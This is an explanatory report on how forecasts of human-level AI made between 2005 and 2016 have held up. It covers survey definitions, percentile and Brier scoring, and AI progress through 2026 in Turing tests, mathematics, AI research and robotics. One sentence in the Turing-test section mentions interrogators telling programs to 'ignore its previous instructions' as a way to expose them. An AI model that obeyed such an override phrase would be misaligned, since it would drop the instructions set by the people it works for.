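# How forecasts of general AI made between 2005 and 2016 have held up

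## What was being forecast, by whom and in what form

Human-level AI is a general term for a machine as capable as a person. People have predicted its arrival since AI research began in the 1950s, but the years from 2005 to 2016 produced an unusual number of dated forecasts. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015), a catalogue by a research group that studies AI forecasting, lists fourteen surveys from that period, and books, interviews and calculations based on computing power added many more dates. As of December 2026 no machine can do every kind of human work, so nobody can yet mark these forecasts simply right or wrong. Any score depends on what the forecaster meant by human-level AI and on the form of the forecast.

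### What forecasters could see

In 2005 AI was useful but mostly out of sight. Boyd (2005), in *Winning car needs no driver*, a report for the Knight Ridder newspapers, described programs that spotted bank fraud, evaluated mortgage applications and organised supplies for Wal-Mart. A race that October, in which five driverless vehicles crossed 132 miles of desert, prompted the report. Stanley, a Volkswagen fitted out at Stanford University, won. Its software relied mainly on machine learning (programs that improve from data instead of following hand-written rules) and probabilistic reasoning (Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues, 2006, *Stanley*). But Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, told the field's American association in the summer of 2005 that no program showed "the resourcefulness of a 2-year-old".

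All these systems were narrow AI, which means each did one kind of task. Pennachin and Goertzel wrote in *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* that the "vast bulk" of the field worked on such programs. Even IBM's Watson, which beat two champions at the television quiz *Jeopardy* in 2011, would have needed substantial reprogramming for insurance or call-centre work, according to Adams, Arel and colleagues in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (2012). Artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI able to do the full range of intellectual tasks people do, was a marginal subject. By the middle of the decade it had become "less taboo (though still far from popular)", in the words of the online history *Artificial General Intelligence*.

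Two events changed the conditions in which people were making forecasts. In autumn 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto won the ImageNet contest, in which programs name the objects in photographs. They used a large neural network, a program that learns by adjusting millions of numerical connections until its outputs fit the examples. Its error rate was about 15%, against 26% for the runner-up. Investment in AI then increased. In *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2015) reported the computer scientist Stuart Russell's view that industry had probably invested more in AI in five years than governments had since the field began. Then in March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's London subsidiary DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players of the board game Go,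 by four games to one. AlphaGo combined neural networks with a search through possible moves.

Anyone who answered before late 2012 had not seen the ImageNet result. Müller and Bostrom (2016) collected the responses for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* between November 2012 and the middle of 2013, soon after that result, and only about four in ten respondents picked neural networks as an approach likely to contribute most. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) surveyed machine learning researchers for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* in May and June 2016, weeks after AlphaGo's win. Even so, the AI systems that respondents had seen were narrow by later standards. In 2015 Muehlhauser wrote that the most general AI system could not beat the whole library of games for the Atari 2600, a 1970s console.

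### Who made the forecasts

Machine learning researchers were first surveyed as a separate group in 2016, when Grace and colleagues wrote to 1,634 authors from the field's two leading conferences and got 352 replies. Earlier surveys also included researchers who took other approaches to AI. Müller and Bostrom, both then at Oxford, polled the hundred most-cited living authors in AI and the members of a Greek professional association.

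AGI researchers worked directly on building general AI, and before 2016 they were a small group with their own conferences. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) covers a typical sample of 21 people questioned at one of these conferences in 2009. All but four were doing AI research; six were doctoral students and one was a software patent attorney. AI Impacts gives one reason to trust such people more than others, which is that their work was closest to what they were predicting. It also gives reasons to trust them less, because optimists are more likely to take up a project and people tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take.

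Futurists write about the long-run course of technology. The best known is Ray Kurzweil, an inventor of speech and handwriting recognition systems, whose book *The Singularity Is Near* came out in 2005. The outsiders are physicists, philosophers, mathematicians and others with no career in AI. In 2014 the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek joined Russell in warning that success in creating AI "would be the biggest event in human history". They described the stakes but gave no date, a recurring problem with physicists' statements on the subject.

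The categories overlap. In 2011 and 2012 the blogger Alexander Kruel put a standard set of questions to dozens of people for his *Interview series on risks from AI*, including Shane Legg, a founder of DeepMind, the machine learning researcher Michael Littman, the statistician Larry Wasserman and the mathematician Timothy Gowers. There were also fewer forecasters than the number of forecasts suggests. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the individual predictions in the main collection came from the earliest AI scientists, from a close-knit group of futurists that formed in the 1990s, or from Kruel's interviewees. People who read and argue with one another tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

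### What counted as human-level AI

A program might prove new theorems, design bridges and write software as well as a good professional, but have no body. Whether it would count as human-level AI depends on the wording of the forecasting question.

Kruel asked about AI that could do programming, engineering, mathematics and science about as well as people can, or better, though "perhaps unevenly". The imaginary program probably qualifies, and the phrase "perhaps unevenly" allows for some weak spots.

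The 2009 conference survey used the Turing test, which a machine passes by conversing well enough to be taken for a person. In the 1950 passage that American Heritage quotes, Alan Turing set a modest standard, predicting that an average questioner would have at most a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. Later forecasters often had something harder in mind, and AI Impacts doubts that the 2009 respondents all meant the same thing. The respondents also disagreed about the order of the milestones as well as their dates. One argued that Nobel-quality science would be easier for a machine than the Turing test, because the machine would have to hide its mental superiority to pass the test. Another thought that a machine might pass a third-grade school exam through better language processing alone, without having a third-grader's intelligence.

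Müller and Bostrom wanted a test of behaviour and wanted to avoid loaded terms such as "artificial general intelligence" and "singularity". They coined "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) for a machine that can do "most human professions" at least as well as an ordinary person. They later conceded that they should have specified what "most" meant, since it could mean more than half of the professions on a list or the professions that most working people do. A program that replaced every kind of specialist office worker might meet the first definition but not the second if most people drive, clean, cook, build or nurse.

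Grace and colleagues kept the term HLMI but defined it more strictly, as arriving when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The imaginary program does not qualify, because it cannot fold a shirt. Their definition also requires machines to cost less than workers. Muehlhauser's attempt at a precise definition required a machine to match the median worker in 95% of occupations, but let it cost up to 10,000 times as much as that worker. A machine that did the job of a $100,000-a-year accountant for $1 billion a year would just meet his cost condition, but would be far too expensive to meet that of Grace and colleagues.

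| Wording | Used by | Kind of definition | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the Turing test | Goertzel and colleagues, 2009 survey | Cognitive-work | How long and how searching the conversation is |
| As good as people at science, mathematics, engineering and programming | *Interview series on risks from AI*, 2011–12 | Cognitive-work | How uneven the abilities may be |
| Most human professions, as well as a typical person | Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | All-work, in a weak form | Whether "most" counts professions or workers |
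| Every task, better and more cheaply | Grace and colleagues, 2016 | All-work | Which task comes last |

A cognitive-work definition is met once AI matches people at intellectual work. An all-work definition also requires physical jobs, so it is met later. The Turing test belongs with the cognitive-work definitions because it needs no body, although conversing well is not the same as doing good science. "Most human professions" is harder to classify, but it belongs with the all-work definitions because so many professions involve handling objects or caring for people. Even so, if "most" is counted generously, AI could meet that definition with much less robotics than "every task" requires.

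The idea behind the all-work definitions predates 2012. Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* recounts that in 2005 the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson proposed replacing the Turing test with an "employment test", in which programs must perform the jobs that people ordinarily do. Partial progress on this test can be measured as the share of jobs that machines can do, whereas a definition that requires every task is not met until machines can do the last one. By then, as Muehlhauser pointed out, they will probably be far better than people at most of the others.

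Small changes in wording had large effects. When Grace and colleagues asked some of their respondents a nearly equivalent question, about when machines could do every occupation, the date for a 50% chance moved from 45 years ahead to 122. Both versions told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption. This separates the arrival of a capability from its spread through the economy. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, treats that distinction as a major source of false disagreement.

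### Percentile forecasts and median dates

Most of the better surveys asked for a percentile forecast, meaning the years by which the event has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened. Someone who answers 2025, 2045 and 2090 gives a 10% chance to arrival by 2025, 40% to the two decades after that, 40% to the period from 2045 to 2090, and 10% to a later date or never. The middle year, 2045, is the forecaster's median date. The forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened by then, but may think arrival in any particular year quite unlikely.

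Researchers can also fix the years and ask for the probabilities, such as the chance of HLMI within 10, 25 and 50 years. The two methods should logically produce the same curve, but people answer them differently. Grace and colleagues had no evidence on which method forecasts better, so they averaged the two.

A group's median date is the middle answer when the answers are put in order. If five people give 2030, 2035, 2040, 2060 and 2300, the median is 2040, but the mean is 2093 because the last answer raises it by about half a century. This happens often in AI surveys because respondents can't name a past year but can name one far in the future, and Müller and Bostrom's form accepted any year up to 5000. Respondents could also choose "never", but Müller and Bostrom left those answers out of their averages, which makes the group look somewhat more hopeful than it was. Grace and colleagues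 fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers, averaged the curves, and took the year at which the average reached 50%. They also call that year a median, but it is not the middle person's answer, and the two figures can differ by years even for the same respondents.

### Accuracy and calibration

A forecast's accuracy is how close it came to what happened. If human-level AI arrives in 2035, a median date of 2040 will have been more accurate than one of 2080. Calibration is how well a forecaster's probabilities match how often events happen. For example, one in ten of the events given a 10% chance should occur. A forecaster can be well calibrated without being very accurate. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

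The Brier score, a common way to grade probabilities, is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Consider three invented forecasts for 2020: an 80% chance that a program can transcribe speech as well as a typist, a 60% chance that a robot can tidy a kitchen, and a 10% chance that a program wins a literary prize. If only the first comes true, the score is (0.04 + 0.36 + 0.01) / 3, or about 0.14.

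- Transcription: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04
- Kitchen: (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36
- Prize: (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01

The average is 0.41 ÷ 3, or about 0.14. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Nearly all the penalty comes from the kitchen robot forecast, because squaring gives the most weight to confident mistakes.

The outcome of one event by one date cannot show whether forecasters were well calibrated. Suppose that a forecaster in 2012 gave human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2022. It did not arrive, which the forecaster had considered nine times as likely as its arrival. But someone who said 1% also expected this outcome, and it is only weak evidence against someone who said 40%. Telling these forecasters apart would require many events, and there is only one. Sarma and colleagues make the same point about forecasts of AGI in general. Adding respondents does not help, because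 170 people who put 10% on the same event are all right or all wrong together. Once human-level AI arrives, its arrival will count in favour of those who gave it a good chance by that date over those who gave it almost none, but a single result could still owe a lot to luck.

A set of dated milestones is far more informative. Grace and colleagues asked about 32 of them, from folding laundry to writing a bestselling book, and expected the nearer ones to help check the experts' accuracy. If the experts were well calibrated, about half of the milestones should be reached by the dates by which they gave them a 50% chance. Experts who are well calibrated on specific tasks may not be on a question as broad as HLMI. The milestones are also not fully independent. A single advance in handling language could make translation, transcription and essay-writing possible at almost the same time, and a forecaster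 who didn't foresee it would give dates that were too late for all three.

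## What AI had done by December 2026, and how to score an unfinished forecast

By December 2026 AI had passed a five-minute Turing test and solved some of the most famous problems in mathematics, but no machine could do the full range of ordinary jobs. Whether a forecast was right therefore depends on how it defined human-level AI. A 2010 forecast of human-level AI by 2025 was right if it meant passing the Turing test, at least for short conversations, but wrong if it meant doing every human task.

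### The Turing test

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran the test in the form Turing proposed. In each game, an interrogator exchanged text messages with a person and a program at the same time for five minutes, then judged which was the person. Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology students and 158 people from Prolific, a website where researchers find paid participants for studies, and analysed 1,023 games. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B. They also tested ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows hand-written rules.

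Interrogators judged GPT-4.5 to be the human in 73% of its games when it had instructions to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. LLaMa scored 56% with the same instructions. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 scored 36% and LLaMa 38%. ELIZA scored 23%, and GPT-4o, which played only without a persona, scored 21%.

By Turing's standard, a program must fool people at least 30% of the time. GPT-4.5 did so even without the persona. But ELIZA came within seven points of that threshold using sixty-year-old methods, which suggests that it is too low to be a useful measure of intelligence. Jones and Bergen used a harder standard, under which interrogators must do no better than guessing. GPT-4.5 with the persona more than met it, since people chose it over the real human nearly three times out of four.

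The interrogators did not press very hard. The median game had eight messages, and in 61% of games the interrogator made small talk. The few who said something bizarre, or told the program to ignore its previous instructions, identified the person more reliably. Expert judges with hours to spare, as in Kurzweil's bet on the Turing test, would be harder to fool. Interrogators also did well when they judged a witness to be the person because that witness didn't know something any AI should know. One respondent to the 2009 conference survey foresaw this difficulty.

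### Mathematics and programming

The definition in Kruel's interviews required AI to be roughly as good as people at science, mathematics, engineering and programming, "perhaps unevenly". The evidence is strongest for mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. This 1859 conjecture tightly limits how far the number of primes can stray from a standard estimate. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several checking programs.

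A person still steered that work. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge started the search in a simpler area of mathematics, then moved it to one where he thought two ideas could be combined. He said Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end.

OpenAI attributed its topology papers of 4 December to an unnamed internal model. The papers disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which held that any space matching the four-dimensional sphere continuously also matches it smoothly. A single exception refutes the conjecture, and GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that Lean accepted a proof that one exists. *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* (Morrison, 2026) points out that one of the model's two arguments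 follows a programme Morrison had helped to develop, and uses objects Morrison had defined with Kevin Walker and Paul Wedrich. Human mathematicians also build on one another's tools, so this hardly counts against the model.

Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* also recorded a "deluge" of 377 OpenAI proofs on 6 October 2026. The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Human mathematicians publish mistakes too, and AI now comfortably meets Kruel's definition at proving hard theorems. School examinations, another milestone in the 2009 survey, are far easier than proving such theorems.

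*AI 2027 Update* (2026), by the forecasting company FutureSearch, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. FutureSearch also followed the "time horizon" kept by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The time horizon is the length of the tasks an AI can complete by itself, measured by how long they take a human. By April 2026 the time horizon was doubling every four months, while forecasters had assumed five and a half.

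Even so, FutureSearch did not expect a "superhuman coder" until 2031. The term means an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company does, much faster and more cheaply. Kruel's wording is less demanding, because a program can be about as good as people at programming and still be worse than the best engineer at some parts of the job.

### AI research

Science is harder to assess than mathematics because no program can check whether a research question is well chosen. The best-measured example is research on AI itself. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judged which ideas to pursue.

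A second OpenAI report under the same main title followed in November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives its estimates of how often agents, programs that carry out a task over many steps, finished without human help. The results were uneven:

| Research task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
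| Would take a person four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Between August and mid-October, the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run and serve models. OpenAI warned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they delegated, so better delegation could account for some of the rise.

OpenAI's researchers also complained about the agents' judgement. In interviews that The Rundown AI summarised, they said that people had come up with the ideas behind the model GPT-6 Astra, but that the company's coding agent had helped produce key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. If the models are starting to supply ideas as well as labour, the main gap between an AI and a human scientist is closing.

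Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Leading meant doing most of a task from a broad instruction, under supervision. Claude supplied some of the ratings behind the estimate. METR then spent eleven weeks examining whether this help was speeding the company up. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. There was no controlled experiment, and outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence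 METR found most informative.

AI meets Kruel's whole definition if "perhaps unevenly" allows for poor judgement about what to study. A stricter reader would wait until AI can run a research project without supervision, and would want more evidence from engineering outside software, where testing a design takes materials and time. A fair way to score a forecast about cognitive work is to test it against both 2026 and a date a few years later.

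### Physical work and whole jobs

Robots lag well behind. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil predicted that by 2027 AI would be able to control robots well enough to do simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. This suggests, though only indirectly, that robots did not yet do such tasks routinely in 2026. Folding laundry is also among the easier kinds of physical work. Plumbing an old house or lifting a frail patient involves more variety, and the consequences of failure are much worse.

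Machines therefore do not meet the definition Grace and colleagues used in 2016, which requires them to do every task better and more cheaply than workers. Their failure to meet that standard for laundry would be enough to rule it out. The cost condition matters too. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October 2026 at list prices, or $600,000 over 250 working days. That is far more than most workers earn, although it covers several agents working at once and OpenAI does not pay list prices.

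Whether AI can do office jobs is harder to judge. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects very rapid progress but rejects the idea that a system like GPT-6 could already automate all white-collar work. He argues in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) that present models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive. A reader who used AI at work every day had told him that the dramatic claims did not match the reader's experience there.

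OpenAI's survey of 101 of its own staff supports the same conclusion. The median researcher said they would give up 40% of the team's headcount to keep frontier agents for three months. The question was hypothetical, but the answer suggests that agents are very valuable to a team and that the team still needs most of its people.

Müller and Bostrom's criterion of "most human professions" is unmet for the same reason. Even if "most" means just over half the professions on a list, a machine has to do each of those jobs from start to finish, not just many separate tasks.

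| Definition | Status in December 2026 | Arrival date to use in scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Turing test, five minutes with ordinary judges | Met | 2025 |
| Turing test, hours with expert judges | Open | Unknown |
| As good as people at science, mathematics, engineering and programming | Met in mathematics, partly met overall | 2026, and again with a date a few years later |
| Most human professions | Unmet | After 2026 |
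| Every task, better and more cheaply | Unmet | After 2026, probably the last to arrive |

### When people now expect the rest

Patel changed his mind in the autumn of 2026. Earlier that year he would have said that superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel 2026), published on 13 November, he wrote that AI as good as the best human AI researchers was at most a couple of years away, and possibly a couple of months. He expected AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. He argues that once AI can do AI research, it will make many years of progress in one.

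Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. In their debate on 27 November, he gave about a 20% chance that a runaway improvement in AI would produce systems better than any human expert before 2029. His opponent, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, gave more than 50% and expected superintelligence in 2027. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows development. Patel hosted all three men, so any agreement among them is not fully independent.

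Dates for automated research are closer still. OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a calculation by Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, who extended the trend in Anthropic's figures and arrived at nearly full automation of its research by the end of 2027. Those figures rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, a short period from which to project another sixteen months. Such forecasts also change quickly in both directions. During 2025, Kokotajlo pushed his median date for the superhuman coder back to late 2029, and in April 2026 he brought it forward by about a year and a half.

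Large surveys give later dates. Sarma and colleagues report that a 2023 survey of AI researchers gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047, thirteen years earlier than a survey the year before. The date for full automation of labour was 2116, down from 2164. These median dates are 69 years apart, which shows how much the definition matters. The respondents answered before any of the results described above, so the survey is a poor guide to what researchers think now.

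### Four tests for an unfinished forecast

The simplest test is whether the forecast year has passed without human-level AI. An unqualified forecast that it would arrive by 2020 has failed, if human-level AI means AI that can do all human work. A median date of 2020 has also done badly, though a median leaves an even chance of a later arrival. This test can only identify forecasts that were too early. A forecast of 2300 can't be shown wrong until AI arrives, so using this test alone would favor late forecasts.

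The early-probability test measures how much chance a forecaster gave to general AI arriving by the end of 2026. Few people were asked about that year, but we can estimate their answer from a percentile forecast by spreading the probability evenly between the stated points. For example, a forecaster who gave 10% by 2020 and 50% by 2035 assigned 40 percentage points to fifteen years, or about 2.7 points a year. We can then use the estimated probability of arrival by the end of 2026 to calculate a Brier score.

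The milestone test compares a forecaster's nearer and more specific predictions with events. It suits the 2016 survey best, because that survey gave dates for 32 tasks, but it also applies to anyone who predicted steps on the way to human-level AI. The order of events matters as much as the dates. A forecaster who expected household robots to come before machine proofs of great theorems had the order wrong, even if their date for human-level AI turns out to be accurate.

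The arrival test compares how well forecasters would have done if AI arrived in a given year. Two useful years are 2030, Patel's date for AI that equals the best experts in every field, and 2040, Erdil's median for full automation. A quick way to score a forecast is to measure how far its median date is from the arrival year. Another is to use the probability the forecaster gave to that year, which can produce a different ranking.

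### A worked example

Suppose two forecasters answered the same question at the end of 2012. Forecaster A gave human-level AI a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2060 and 90% by 2100. Forecaster B gave the same chances by 2020, 2035 and 2070. Neither median date has passed, so the date test cannot distinguish between their forecasts.

For the early-probability test, A's first 10 points cover the eighteen years from 2013 to 2030, fourteen of which will have passed by the end of 2026. B's first 10 points cover only the years through 2020, so six years of its next period will also have passed by then.

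- A: 10 × 14/18 = 7.8%
- B: 10 + 40 × 6/15 = 26%

If the definition is still unmet at the end of 2026, A's Brier score is 0.006 and B's is 0.068, so A is slightly ahead. The chance of non-arrival was 92% in A and 74% in B, so the outcome was only about 1.25 times as likely under A as under B. But if the question used a cognitive-work definition, and we count that as met in 2026, the same forecasts score 0.85 for A and 0.55 for B, which puts B well ahead.

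The arrival test uses the same even spread to find the chance each forecaster gave to a single year.

| Year of arrival | A's probability for that year | B's probability for that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.6% | 2.7% |
| 2032 | 1.3% | 2.7% |
| 2040 | 1.3% | 1.1% |
| 2050 | 1.3% | 1.1% |

B scores better than A if general AI arrives in 2030, and B gave 2032 twice the probability that A did. If general AI arrives in 2040, the two measures conflict. B's median date is off by only five years and A's by twenty, but A gave 2040 slightly more probability because B had put half its probability on the years up to 2035.

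One way to settle the conflict is to treat the forecast as a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI will have arrived by 2030, 2040, 2050 and 2060, and average the four Brier scores. If AI arrives in 2040, B scores 0.12 and A scores 0.31, so B is clearly better. If it arrives in 2050, the scores are close, at 0.15 for B and 0.18 for A. If it arrives in 2060, A is better, with 0.11 to B's 0.24.

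The even spread is convenient, but it distorts the results. A's yearly probability more than doubles between 2030 and 2031, which no real person would believe, only because 2030 is one of the three years the question pinned down. The method also gives no probabilities for the years after the 90% point. A gap of a few tenths of a percentage point, like the one between A and B for 2040, is therefore too small to support a verdict.

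Group forecasts need more care, because a curve interpolated between a survey's median answers for 10%, 50% and 90% probability may not match the view of any respondent, or the average of all of them. Where the individual answers survive, it is better to work out each person's probability for 2026 and then combine the results.

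## Expert surveys from 2005 to 2013

Seven surveys from these years reported enough detail to compare. In the three earliest, respondents chose a single date or a range of years. From 2009 the organisers asked for percentile forecasts, which can be scored. The economist Robin Hanson also polled about ten AI experts, but he asked them about past progress, so his poll belongs with the arguments for distant dates.

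### Single dates, 2005 to 2007

William Sims Bainbridge of the US National Science Foundation consulted 26 contributors to a series of reports on "converging technologies" (nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science). *Survey of NBIC Applications* (Bainbridge, 2005) listed 76 possible breakthroughs and asked when each would be substantially achieved. One was having the computing power and knowledge to build machines "functionally equivalent to the human brain". The median answer for it was 2085, the latest of the 76. Bainbridge gave no response rate, and AI Impacts' *Bainbridge Survey* notes that few of the contributors worked in AI.

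The panel's other forecasts give some idea of its accuracy. It expected affordable sequencing of any individual's genome in 2035, which was far too late. It also expected that by 2025 many people would carry an AI advisor that understood their emotions and helped them with decisions. That forecast did well, since people were by then using chatbots on their phones in roughly that way, although it is debatable whether chatbots understand emotions. But the panel expected a machine equivalent to a brain to take another sixty years, which now looks much too long, though nobody can yet say by how much.

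In 2006 Dartmouth College held a conference, AI@50, to mark fifty years since the meeting there that launched the field. Participants voted on the earliest date at which machines would "simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence". The question echoes the proposal for the 1956 meeting, which *The Dartmouth College Artificial Intelligence Conference* (Moor, 2006) quotes. Müller and Bostrom later obtained the results from the organisers. Of 123 answers, 50 (41%) were "more than 50 years" and another 50 were "never". Fourteen people chose 26 to 50 years, three chose 11 to 25, and six chose ten years or less, which had proved wrong by 2016.

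The question's wording probably made the answers more pessimistic. When the same audience voted on when people would understand the brain's architecture well enough to simulate human thought, only 14% of 110 answers were "never", and 46% fell within fifty years, compared with 19% for "every other aspect of human intelligence". Some people evidently thought a machine that could simulate thought would still lack something. AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* reports Muehlhauser's suggestion that respondents may have taken the question to include consciousness, and that many of them were probably students. If so, the 41% who answered "never" were partly answering a philosophical question, and no achievement in mathematics or programming would prove them wrong.

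Bruce Klein, a futurist who then worked at the AGI company Novamente, got a very different result in 2007 from an online poll that asked "When will AI surpass human-level intelligence?" About half of the 888 answers were dates before 2050, according to AI Impacts' *Klein AGI Survey*. Surpassing people should take longer than matching them, so the respondents were more optimistic about human-level AI than the date suggests. But Klein had recruited "friends", who were likely to be AGI enthusiasts like him, and the large sample doesn't correct for that.

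### The AGI conference of 2009

Goertzel and colleagues surveyed only 21 people at the 2009 AGI conference in Washington (AGI-09), but they asked about specific achievements: when AI would pass the Turing test, solve problems as well as a third-grade pupil (a child of about nine), do Nobel-quality science, and surpass human ability altogether. Respondents answered on paper, under their own names, and the response rate is unknown.

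Each person gave a best guess along with dates for 10%, 25%, 75% and 90% confidence. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* treats the best guess as a 50% date, which fits every answer except one. The median dates for a 50% chance were 2030 for the third-grade exam, 2040 for the Turing test and 2045 for Nobel-quality work. The median 10% date was 2020 for all three.

Some respondents expected much faster progress than these medians suggest. According to a blog post by one respondent to Goertzel and colleagues' survey, 42% of the 21 people surveyed, or nine, expected a machine to pass the Turing test within ten to twenty years. A third expected Nobel-quality science by the 2020s. According to a summary of Goertzel and colleagues' chart, eleven people expected superhuman AI by the 2040s, while nine answered "never". In the journal version, *How long until human-level AI?*, Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel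 (2011) stress how strongly the experts disagreed on both the dates and the order of the milestones.

The organisers also asked what would happen if AGI research received $100 billion a year, although a typo turned this into $1 billion on some forms. The forecast dates moved by only a few years. Many respondents thought progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs by a few capable people, and some feared that so much money would slow the field down by turning researchers into administrators. Goertzel and colleagues considered these doubts sincere, since the respondents were the people who would have received the money. The doubts were mistaken, or at least a poor guide to what followed, since the AI of 2026 resulted from enormous spending on computing and data.

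### Winter Intelligence and the Kruel interviews

In January 2011 the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford, polled the audience at its Winter Intelligence conference. *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) reports 35 responses, a response rate of about 41%. Its definition was a machine that "can substitute for humans in virtually all cognitive tasks", including those that need scientific creativity, common sense or social skills. This is a cognitive-work definition because it doesn't require a body, but it is much stricter than Kruel's.

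The median dates for human-level AI were 2028 for a 10% chance, 2050 for 50% and 2150 for 90%. The middle half of the 50% dates ran from 2040 to 2080, and the earliest was 2030. Two respondents thought human-level AI was impossible. Eight respondents worked in AI or robotics, eight in computer science or engineering and six in philosophy, and the rest came from fields ranging from literature to physics. Sandberg and Bostrom warned that the audience was self-selected and included visiting groups whose members probably thought alike.

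They also asked how likely Watson was to win at *Jeopardy* the following month. The median answer was 64.5%, and Watson won. That gives the median a Brier score of 0.13, where lower is better and a 50% forecast would have scored 0.25. Philosophers were the most doubtful, with a median of 50%, but the differences between fields were not statistically significant. A mildly correct forecast of one quiz match a month ahead is only slight evidence of skill at forecasting decades ahead, but hardly any other survey of the time included a question that could be checked so soon.

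Kruel's interviews began in the same year. His question assumed favourable political and economic conditions and no catastrophe, which favoured somewhat earlier dates. AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* counts 37 interviewees, but only 20 gave a full set of numbers, with medians of 2025, 2035 and 2070. Twenty-seven gave answers precise enough for a larger collection of predictions. AI Impacts classes ten of them as AGI researchers, thirteen as other AI researchers, one as a futurist and three as none of these.

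The 2035 median is fifteen years earlier than the median in Winter Intelligence. Part of the gap must come from the definitions, since Kruel allowed uneven abilities and left out common sense and social skills. The surveys also asked different people. The missing 17 could have changed the median a lot, since someone who thinks the idea is confused, or that AI is centuries off, may well decline to name three years.

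### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

Müller and Bostrom's survey was the largest attempt before 2016 to reach working AI researchers. Between November 2012 and May 2013, they emailed four groups and asked by what year there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that HLMI existed, meaning a machine that could carry out "most human professions".

| Group | Replies | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
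| Philosophy and Theory of AI conference, 2011 | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Two AGI conferences, Oxford, 2012 | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of about 250 (10%) | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| 100 most-cited living AI authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All replies | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

People in the first group mostly did theoretical work and were often critical of large claims for AI. Most people in the other three groups did technical work. Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences that the first two groups attended, which helps explain why those groups replied at much higher rates.

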